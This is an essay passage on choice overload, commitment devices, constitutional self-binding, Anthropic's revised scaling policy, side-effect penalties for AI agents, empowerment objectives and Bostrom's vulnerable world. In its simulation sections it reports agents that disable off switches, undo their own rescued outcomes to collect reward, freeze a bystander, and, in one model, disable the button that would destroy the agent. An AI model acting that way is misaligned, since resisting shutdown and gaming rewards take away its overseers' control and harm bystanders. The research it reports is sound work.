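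Suppose that 12 per cent of shoppers buy something when there are 6 jams. Dean and colleagues take this figure from the original study, and it is lower than 30 per cent probably because it includes shoppers who walked past the table. If each jam has the same independent chance of appealing to a shopper, that chance is about 2 per cent, and about 40 per cent of shoppers should buy one when there are 24. If only 15 per cent do, overload has prevented most of the expected sales, yet more options would appear to have helped in an ordinary test. The assumption of independence is too generous, as Dean and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who dislikes jam will probably dislike all 24.

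The result also depends on which jams happen to be picked for the small menu. In another of their examples, 23 of the 24 jams are gooseberry, which 10 per cent of people like, and one is strawberry, which everyone likes. Six jams picked at random will leave out the strawberry three times in four. Only 10 per cent of shoppers would then buy from the small menu, and the large menu would look better even if its size put most shoppers off buying.

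Dean and colleagues therefore propose comparing the large menu with many smaller menus taken from it. They recruited 2,000 people online and got usable data from 1,832. Participants chose among sums written out in words, such as "three plus zero plus nine minus two", and each point was worth 50 cents. The default, which was already selected on the screen, was worth 7 points. Of the 12 alternatives, two were worth more (8 and 10 points), one was worth the same and nine were worth less. Everyone chose once from the full menu and nine times from small menus that contained the default and one or two alternatives. There were 78 such small menus.

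People kept the default 22 per cent of the time with the full list and 71 per cent of the time with the short lists, so comparing the averages would have shown no overload. But most short lists contained nothing better than the default. On a few of those that did, people kept the default significantly less often than they did with the full list. Every sum on the short lists was also on the full list, so some people offered the full list must have missed a sum they preferred to the default.

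They also applied a stricter standard, which assumes that each person has a fixed ranking of the options, though rankings may differ between people. Suppose there are three alternatives to the default. When any one is offered alone, 20 per cent of people choose it over the default, and when any two are offered, 40 per cent leave the default. Then nobody can prefer two of the alternatives to the default, because the two groups would overlap and fewer than 40 per cent would leave. Offering all three should therefore lead 60 per cent to leave. If only 50 per cent do, some people are choosing inconsistently, but an ordinary test would not detect this because 50 per cent is still more than 40.

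By this standard, only about 10 per cent of people should have kept the default with the full list. People also kept it too often when there were just two alternatives to it. Gustafsson can set overload aside because his proof needs only three options. But if three options can be too many, the trouble probably comes more from the effort of working out what each is worth than from the length of the list. His insurance example still avoids this problem, since it is easy to see that a free policy is better than the same policy at a price.

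Dean and colleagues suggest one plausible explanation, that people decide examining the options isn't worth the effort. Economists call this rational inattention, and the small stakes support it. Finding the sum worth 10 points added $1.50 to a participant's bonus if that question counted, but only one of the ten questions did, so it was worth 15 cents on average. Someone who took 7 points to avoid doing twelve sums for 15 cents may have chosen sensibly.

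The experiment also does not show that people would have done better with a shorter list. Only 23 of the 78 short lists contained anything better than the default, so a person who always chose perfectly from a random short list would earn 7.6 points on average. With the full list, 22 per cent of people kept the default 7 points, so the others could bring the overall average to 7.6 by earning about 7.8 on average, and one sum was worth 10. A short list is much better than the full one only if whoever shortened it knew which sums were good.

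The experiment also doesn't show how common overload is. Dean and colleagues deliberately made the choice hard to see whether their test could detect overload that other tests would miss. They applied the same test to an experiment by Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in which people chose from every possible subset of six lotteries, and found no overload. The default in that experiment was obviously worse than the lotteries, so people had a good reason to keep looking.

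### Shortening a list without destroying options

In all these experiments, one person chooses from a menu, usually alone and within minutes. A generation seldom chooses this way. When people in 2200 decide how to use a continent's farmland, seed breeders will compare seeds, engineers will compare turbines, and most people will rely on their advice. A society may therefore be able to handle more options than any one person could. A parliament with too many proposals might also put off deciding, but none of the experiments tested this.

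Most proposed causes of choice overload involve the effort of searching and comparing. As the number of options grows, the best ones become more alike, there is more information to read, and people spend longer ruling out options that don't suit them. People can reduce this effort without removing any options. Suppose a gene bank holds 10,000 wheat samples and a breeder cannot tell which to try. If the staff destroy all but 30, she will find it much easier to choose, but the 30 are unlikely to include the one she needs. If they sort the samples by resistance to drought and disease, she can start with 30 promising ones and return for more.

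Having many options has some drawbacks that good sorting would not remove. Scheibehenne and colleagues mention regret about attractive options that people turned down, and the high expectations that a large selection creates. These resemble Gerald Dworkin's burdens of choice, and they come from knowing that the options exist. Someone who cares only about outcomes should count them against keeping an option. They are mostly small in these experiments, though, such as the difference between ratings of 5.5 and 6.3 out of 7 for a chocolate. Later generations who want to avoid them can also shorten their own lists, but they cannot restore an option that an earlier generation destroyed.

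People alive now are also badly placed to shorten the list of options for later generations. Overload is worst for people who don't know what they want, and Chernev's participants who did know gained from the larger selection. Later generations will know their own wants far better than anyone alive now can, so anyone who cut the list to spare them trouble would be relying on guesses.

Defaults are another common remedy, and they require no effort from the chooser. But they also steer people, as with the 22 per cent who kept 7 points when they could have had 10. Successors will inherit defaults even if no one intends it, because the constitution, power grid and farming system they are born into will continue unless they change them. If the alternatives are numerous and hard to compare, people may keep what they inherited even when it suits them badly. No one would have removed any options,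 but the alternatives would be less open than they look on Côté's measure, which is based on how likely people are to succeed in taking an option. Overload is therefore a reason to leave successors not only the alternatives but also good records of how they work and what they cost.

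## Field trials and institutions that bind later choices

Temptation can lead people to choose badly even when the options are easy to compare. A dieter can know that the cake is worse for him than the fruit and still eat it. People who expect to give in sometimes use *precommitment*, deliberately removing or penalising their own later options, as Schelling's dieters did by betting that they would keep to their diets. If precommitment works, having fewer options can leave a person better off even when she faces no rival. A generation that expected its successors to give in to temptation might then claim a reason to bind them.

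### Why a smaller menu can be better

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model this problem. As in Kreps's theory, people first choose a menu and later pick something from it, but each dish now has two values. One, *u*, is how good the dish is for the person by his own calm judgement. The other, *v*, is how strongly it tempts him once it is in front of him. He picks the dish with the highest total of the two, and he also suffers from whatever tempted him most:

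value of a menu = highest (*u* + *v*) − highest *v*

Suppose Omar is trying to eat better. Fish is worth 10 to him and doesn't tempt him, while a burger is worth 4 and does. The table shows what each menu is worth to him if the temptation is weak (*v* = 3) or strong (*v* = 8).

| Menu | Weak temptation | Strong temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Fish only | 10 | 10 |
| Burger only | 4 | 4 |
| Fish and burger | 7 | 4 |

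If the temptation is weak, Omar still eats the fish when the menu also has a burger, but resisting the burger leaves him 3 worse off. If the temptation is strong, he eats the burger and is no better off than if the menu had no fish. In both cases he should book the restaurant that serves only fish. In Kreps's model, the longer menu could never be worse than the shorter one.

The weak case is a problem for the view that options matter only if people take them, because an option Omar turns down still makes his evening worse. Someone who cares only about outcomes can reply that his struggle to turn it down is itself an outcome.

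In this formula only the strongest temptation counts, so adding chips that tempt Omar no more than the burger would change nothing. That seems wrong if he doesn't know what he will crave. Suppose he craves the burger on half of all evenings and the chips on the other half, and resisting either craving lowers the value of the menu by 3. A menu of fish and burger is then worth 8.5 on average, because he has to struggle on only half the evenings. If the menu also has chips, he has to struggle every evening, and it is worth 7.

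The model also assumes that Omar is calm when he books the restaurant and weak only when he sits down to eat. Anyone who uses it to justify restricting someone else's choices must assume that the person imposing the restriction is the calm one.

### Locked savings and cigarette deposits

Economists have offered people real contracts of this kind. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that locked their money until a date or balance they chose. It paid 4 per cent interest, the same as an ordinary account. Clients could still withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area.

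Of the 710 people offered the locked account, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened one. After a year, the average savings of everyone assigned to receive the offer, including those who declined, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the group the bank left alone. That was 81 per cent of their average savings before the trial, but the estimate is imprecise and barely significant by a lenient standard. A third group got a visit urging them to save in their existing accounts. Average savings did not rise by significantly more in the group assigned to the offer than in this third group, but people in the offer group were more likely to have increased their savings at all.

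Results varied widely around the averages. Half the accounts received no deposits after the opening one, and only six of the 62 clients who set a target balance reached it within the year. But when 110 accounts with a target date came due, the owners of 109 left the money where it was. These owners seem to have approved of the restriction after living with it.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher contract with the same bank. Smokers put money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the rest lost it to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11 per cent) signed. Signers put in about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over those six months. At a surprise test a year after the offer, with no money at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4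 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom 9 to 15 per cent had quit.

The contract alone probably could not have done this. Among the smokers tested in the largest wave of the trial, 18.7 per cent of those offered the contract passed, compared with 13.7 per cent of the control group. Only nine of those who passed had signed. Even if none of the nine would have quit without it, they account for less than three of the five percentage points. The rest must come from people who turned the contract down, either by chance or because, as Giné and colleagues suggest, hearing about it made quitting seem more possible.

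Two thirds of the signers failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Most had deposited less than the people who succeeded, and several said they had at least spent less on cigarettes, which may have partly offset the loss.

### People who accept a commitment and then fail

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested whether such contracts hurt some of the people who sign them, in a trial with 913 people on low incomes, also on Mindanao. Everyone received an ordinary savings account and a personal savings plan. Half could also commit to regular deposits and choose the penalty they would pay if they stopped. A quarter could open a copy of the locked account from the earlier trial.

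The contract with regular deposits raised savings by an average of 429 pesos among everyone who received the offer, compared with 148 pesos for the locked account. People in the control group saved 27 pesos. The locked account's effect was within 4 per cent of the original result, which makes both trials more credible.

But only 27 per cent took the contract with deposits, and 55 per cent of those broke it and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of those who broke it stopped depositing right after opening the account, so they paid the penalty and gained almost no savings. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because illness and lost work would have interrupted people at every stage, whereas most clients either quit at once or finished. John thinks many had set a penalty too small to overcome their reluctance to save.

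Her explanation is that people who only partly understand their own weakness can do worse than those who understand it well. Someone who knows that she is weak, but not how weak, picks a small penalty that then fails to stop her. Someone who knows herself well sees that a small penalty would fail, and either demands a large one or doesn't sign. Her data fit this explanation. Among people equally prone to procrastination, those more aware of it were less likely to sign, and the more aware people who did sign set higher penalties and broke their contracts less often.

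People can fail a contract without being harmed by it, as she acknowledges, since an attempt can do some good. Still, failure is common. In the earlier studies she compares, only a fifth of people who bet on their own weight loss won, though 63 per cent of those who pledged to keep going to a gym did.

### Who wants to be bound

If people bind themselves because they know their weaknesses, those who know they are weakest should be the most eager to do it. In the Philippine savings trial, women who were impatient about money now but patient about money later were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the locked account. The difference among men was small and could have been due to chance.

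Later evidence is more mixed. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. Although someone who trusted herself would always take the money outright, 64 per cent chose the condition for 8 visits, 49 per cent for 12 and 32 per cent for 16. The 12-visit condition raised attendance by about three and a half visits, so it appears to have worked.

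The experimenters then offered the opposite condition, $80 only for coming *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, and those who accepted one kind of condition tended to accept the other. Presumably few people need protection from going to the gym too often, so some were probably misjudging what the offers were worth. Telling members that people like them overestimate how often they will come made them less willing to accept the condition, as John would expect. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who accepted the conditions for more visits ended up worse off by $8 to $19 on average, mostly because so many missed the target. Those estimates depend on a model of how people discount the future, and the researchers do not claim that they hold for other contracts or behaviours.

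DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, studied about 4,500 people who pawned valuables in Mexico City. The usual loan lets borrowers repay at any time within three months, and if they don't, they lose the valuables and any money already paid. Borrowers put their chance of recovering the pawn at 92 per cent on average, but 44 per cent of the loans ended in default. Some borrowers got the usual loan, some had to pay in monthly instalments with a small fee for lateness, and some could choose between the two.

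Only 11 per cent of borrowers given a choice picked the instalments. Imposing them cut defaults by 7.7 percentage points and the cost of borrowing by 19 per cent, and people who would not have chosen them gained at least as much as anyone. Impatience cannot easily explain why they refused, because a borrower would have to discount the future at over 1,000 per cent to prefer the usual loan. Overconfidence may explain it better, since borrowers who don't expect to default would see little reason to commit to instalments.

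This is the best evidence in these trials for removing other people's options for their own good. But the benefit is an average, measured in pesos. The data prove only that at least 28 per cent of borrowers saved money, although under a statistical model hardly anyone would lose. The experimenters also knew exactly what a good result was (keeping one's jewellery at the lowest cost) and compared thousands of loans over a few months. A generation that binds its successors knows much less about what they will want and cannot run such a trial.

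Helping people overcome weakness of will need not remove any of their options. Derksen, Kerwin and Reynoso (2024) found that ordinary appointments for HIV tests, which people can still skip, could substitute for hard commitment devices, particularly for people with self-control problems.

### Elster's change of mind about constitutions

In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew stop their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs to be let go. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made this the model of rational self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He extended it to constitutions, which can put some decisions beyond the reach of later majorities. A country that expects to panic in a war, for example, can entrench the right to a trial while it is calm.

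In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) Elster withdrew much of this. Ulysses bound himself, but the people who write a constitution often bind others, such as a rival party, a poorer class or people not yet born. A society has no single will that could be calm one day and tempted the next. He also doubted that founders are calmer than later generations, since countries tend to write constitutions after wars and revolutions.

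In 1791 the members of the French Constituent Assembly barred themselves from sitting in the next legislature, a close political parallel to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The American founders, by contrast, forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress end the import of slaves. The people this rule harmed most had no part in making it, and it did not protect anyone from his own weakness.

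Elster's earlier view still has some merit. Generations overlap, as Madison told Jefferson, so many of the people a constitution restrains next year voted for it this year. A later majority that could amend a rule but doesn't has also, in a way, adopted it, much like the savers who left their money in the account when it matured. And some rules create options instead of removing them, because no majority could decide anything without rules for when to hold elections and how to count votes.

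None of these replies justifies a rule that nobody can amend. The founders' generation stops overlapping with later ones within a century, and people who cannot change a rule do not adopt it by leaving it in place. Ulysses also chose a restraint that fitted one known danger and ended once his ship had passed the island. Founders who cite his example would have to name the temptation and say when the restraint ends. They would also need a reason to think that a successor who disagrees with them is tempted rather than right.

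### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can bind its later managers more plausibly than a generation can bind its successors, because it remains one organisation with one set of aims. AI developers have tried to do this with safety pledges. The best known is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If the company could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said that in such a case the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

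Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports with outside reviewers, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Firstpost reports that the company confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer keep its promise to pause or delay new models if their development outran its safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who used Elster's image, preferring flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

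Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quoting the company's blog). Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

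The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

Whether the change was a lapse depends on which model of choice fits it. In Kreps's model, a chooser who learns something new should use it, and Anthropic says it learned that its rivals would not stop. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the commitment exists to defeat the pull of the forbidden option, and a critic can say that pressure from competitors was the obvious temptation for an AI company in 2023. Outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone whether the company had learned something or given in, because it would have deleted the clause in either case. Anthropic's argument also has some force even if competition was foreseeable. A smoker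 gets the full health benefit of quitting even if no one else quits, but a developer that pauses alone may reduce the danger very little.

The pledge was in any case a weak form of binding. In the Philippines, the bank held the money, its technicians ran the urine tests, and a smoker could not rewrite his contract in the fifth month. Anthropic judged its own compliance, could revise its own policy, had promised regular updates, and had staked only its reputation. Exley and Naecker (2017), in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, report that people want commitments more when others can see them, so a public pledge may also attract companies that mainly want to look responsible. Anthropic's changelog for version 3.4, published on 8 July 2026, lists four further revisions since February. The July text has the same main headings as version 3.0, including the appendix on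 competitors.

Even so, the pledge may have done some good in the 29 months it lasted, as a failed attempt to quit did for some smokers. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company cannot release itself from a law, and the law binds every developer it covers. This weakens the argument from competition, though companies can still point to rivals in countries without such a law. Because a law also binds firms that never promised anything, it is not self-binding in Elster's sense. A later legislature can still repeal it.

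## Simulated AI agents rewarded for keeping options open

Programmers can control an AI agent more tightly than a company can control its managers, because they write the agent's objective. Some researchers have made keeping options open part of that objective. Their simulations are a useful test of the conservation principle, because an agent follows a rule exactly as written, even where the researchers overlooked something.

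Most of these agents learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its way. Nobody can list everything the agent should leave intact, so researchers have looked for one general penalty for side effects.

Designers often get an agent's reward wrong and correct it later, but the correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) therefore argue in *Conservative Agency* that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even while nobody knows which goal that is. Their reasoning resembles Carter's argument from ignorance.

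### Two penalties for closing off options

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) measure lost options by comparing what the agent can reach from the current state of its world with what it could reach from a *baseline*, a reference state that the designers choose. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, less if getting there would take many steps, and 0 if it can never get there.

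penalty = average, over all states, of the fall in reachability compared with the baseline

total reward = task reward − β × penalty

Where reachability has risen, the formula counts the change as zero, so new options never make up for lost ones.

Suppose a small world has 100 states. The agent could reach all of them from the baseline, but only 70 after pushing a box into a corner. If we ignore travel time, the penalty is 0.3. With β at 50, the agent loses 15 points, so it will take a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. It would still break eggs if making an omelette earned enough points. β therefore sets how much loss of options is acceptable, as "unduly" does in Brown Weiss's principle. Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trying eight values in each world and keeping the one that gave the best results. They could do this only because they already knew which results were best.

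Turner and his co-authors propose *attainable utility preservation*, which uses goals instead of states. For each goal on a list, the agent estimates how much reward it could earn by pursuing that goal from now on.

penalty = total, over all goals, of the change in attainable reward compared with doing nothing

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ (total attainable reward after doing nothing)

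This penalty applies to gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that its designers have shut down can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, each only a few squares across, with 30 randomly generated goals. They scored agents partly on things the reward left out, such as whether the agent had wedged a crate in a corner, bumped into a person or disabled its off switch. An ordinary agent failed three of the five tests. An agent with the new penalty and an accurate model of its world passed all five, and a simpler version that learned without such a model failed only the off-switch test. Because the researchers judged agents by results, these successes support the claim that options are useful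 for the outcomes they enable, but they are not evidence either way on whether options are good in themselves.

The penalty could also stop an agent from finishing its task. Reaching the target square ended the simulation, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal. This made the penalty for finishing equal to λ. The task reward was 1, so agents with λ above 1 never reached the target.

### The choice of baseline

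Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant to show what can go wrong with the baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a square on the other side of the belt. It can walk around the belt or walk through the dish and knock it off, and both routes take equally long.

If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the sushi is uneaten in that state, and nobody can restore it once the person eats. Agents with either of the new penalties therefore took the sushi off the belt, while an agent with no penalty usually left it alone. The rule led the agents to prevent a person from eating dinner, which is irreversible but good. Brown Weiss's principle of conserving the planet's quality also uses the starting state as its baseline, but unlike the agents' rule, it leaves room for judgement about what counts as worse.

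The designers could instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. That solves the sushi problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase continued to count as a departure from the baseline. Several versions of the agent collected their reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

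The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both passed the sushi, vase and box tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing can be harmful. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a generation makes no new decisions, people go on burning fuel and depleting soils, so a rule with this baseline would not penalize the losses that their present course would cause anyway.

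### From a few squares to SafeLife

Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Its worlds have billions of possible states, and disturbing one pattern can cause changes that spread. The first agents trained on it did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

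Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation there with a single extra goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that its reward ignored. On four tasks, it did about 28, 39, 63 and 75 per cent as much damage as an agent trained by the same method without the penalty. It earned more reward than the unpenalised agent on the first two tasks, less on the third and about the same on the fourth.

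It is surprising that one arbitrary goal could protect patterns unrelated to it. The researchers suspect that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, since wrecking a factory makes almost any goal there harder to achieve. If that holds outside simulations, people who want to keep options open might not need a complete list of them, which would ease the problem of counting options. But the choice of goal mattered. When the researchers generated it by a simpler random method, the penalty cut damage by 48 per cent on one task and made no difference on another.

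With a penalty five times stronger, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher settings it stopped moving altogether. Brown Weiss's critics feared that conserving options would mean changing nothing, as it did for the agent at those highest settings.

### Rewarding a person's control

Both penalties protect what the *agent* can do, in the hope that people's options will survive as a by-product. A third approach rewards the agent for what a person can do. It uses *empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. In simple form,

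control = uncertainty about what happens next − uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did

and empowerment is the highest control the person could have under any way of choosing actions. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Someone with four buttons that play four different songs has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons play the same song, she has none. She also has none if each button plays a song at random, because pressing one tells us nothing about what we will hear.

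Empowerment measures only how much control an agent has, so it can miss losses. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent's empowerment might stay the same if it replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase. Relative reachability would register the loss because it checks every state separately. Krakovna and colleagues also expect an agent that maximised its own empowerment to interfere with other people, as the sushi agents did.

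Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. They reason that writing predictable code gives the programmer little control over the final program, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They trained it on continuations that ran only as long as their total probability under a language model stayed above a threshold. In the version they tested with people, the threshold was about one in sixteen.

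Eighteen people tried the empowerment assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight per cent said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from it. But it made far fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and they were about half as long, so people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The study also used competitive programming puzzles, where the programmer's goal is already fixed.

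People's enjoyment may be a poor guide to how much control they have. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, reports meaningful potential for the assistants to disempower users. It suggests that developers who optimise for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines users' control in the long run.

### When helping one person costs another

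An assistant that increases its user's options can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less control than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 random layouts.

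| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. In the last two, the assistant with the empowerment objective did much less harm. Yang and colleagues think that the assistant focused on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze him to stop it. The empowerment assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's control, so it had less reason to stop him.

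These figures also depend on the baseline. In one layout the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The bystander had less control than he would have had with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box, but no less than with an assistant that did nothing. Designers have to decide whether failing to open an option counts as closing it before they can measure how much control a bystander loses.

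One remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's control rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. They weighted both people equally and acknowledge that they cannot tell from the model whether equal weighting is right.

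### Adding up people's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure of human power based on the goals a person might have, whether or not she actually has them.

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of achieving the goal)²

This measure of power squares the probability of each outcome, which favors reliable choices. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes among them, has 0 bits. Each of those outcomes has a squared probability of a quarter, so the four add up to 1, and the base-2 logarithm of 1 is 0.

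The measure of power also allows for mistakes, so extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose a shopper picks the jam she wants about 60 per cent of the time from 6 jars, but only 24 per cent of the time from 24. Her power is then 2.1 with 6 jars and 1.4 with 24. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that an agent with this objective would tend to offer a limited menu. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible act, and would make commitments in advance so that people could plan around it.

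To combine different people's power, they add up 2 to the power of −ξ × power for each person, where a lower total is better. With ξ at 1, two people with 1 bit each give a total of 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain to the other can make up for the loss. If two others start with 1 bit each, though, large enough gains to both can improve the total. Protecting one person's last bit against the gains of a thousand such people requires ξ to be about 10. The choice of ξ therefore matters when weighing living people against their successors, who may be far more numerous.

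In Heitzig and Potham's model, an agent with this objective usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently end the help that gives the person power. An agent built to preserve human options would thus remove one of the most important, the option of getting rid of the agent. Heitzig and Potham are not sure this is undesirable, since the agent disables the button only when doing so raises human power as they measure it. They proved these results for toy models, mostly with one person, and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

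None of these simulations includes a later generation, and the programmers have fixed what the simulated people can do and which goals count. Yang and colleagues measured control only three steps ahead, so an assistant could have scored well when it took an action that left the bystander free for three moves but trapped on the fourth.

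## The historical record of closing off dangerous technologies

To protect people's other options, Heitzig and Potham's simulated agent takes away their option to destroy it. People use a similar argument to justify banning certain technologies. Letting readers light candles in a library gives them one more option, but a fire could destroy the library and the options it offers. Some options destroy others when anyone uses them, so a generation that leaves every option open may leave its successors with fewer.

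### A weapon that anyone could make

The best-known version of this argument is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody could put it back, because people cannot un-invent things.

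Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its present condition. In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or something as bad happens, such as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

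Bostrom's main example starts from the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. A government could close its physics departments, but students would guess why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would lie around for years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which today would mean over 8,000 people.

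Persuading would-be attackers to give up would not reduce the risk much. Suppose that devastating civilisation takes between 1 and 8,000 attackers, and that every doubling in that range is equally likely, so the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 4,000 and 8,000. Halving the number of willing attackers removes the danger in only one of the roughly thirteen doublings, so the risk falls by about 8 per cent. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5 to 10 per cent.

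A commenter in the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes disaster look inevitable, although Bostrom doesn't say that it is. If each century carried a 10 per cent chance of drawing a black ball, the chance of drawing one within 2,000 years would be 88 per cent. But if better defences halved the risk every century, the chance of ever drawing one would be only about 19 per cent. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance.

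### What a ban costs

Banning a technology means losing its benefits. Bostrom thinks ending all invention would itself be a catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation", so he recommends avoiding particular technologies instead. Enriching uranium with lasers, for example, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also make bomb material easier to produce.

He also thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters. If researchers improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks before anyone can easily make new pathogens, successors may be able to have both. This doesn't work if defences remain much harder to develop than weapons.

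Enforcing a ban on a dangerous technology can do far more harm than giving up the technology. If a bomb were easy to make, a state would have to watch everybody to stop every individual from making one. Bostrom describes a system in which all citizens wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs analyse the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. But he acknowledges that such a system could help despots put down rebellions, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Enforcement could therefore leave later generations with fewer options than the weapon would have.

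Waiting until a danger appears may not work either, because building such a system would take years and the warning might come only hours ahead. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but a later tyrant would then only have to switch it on. He does not say whether the protection would be worth this risk.

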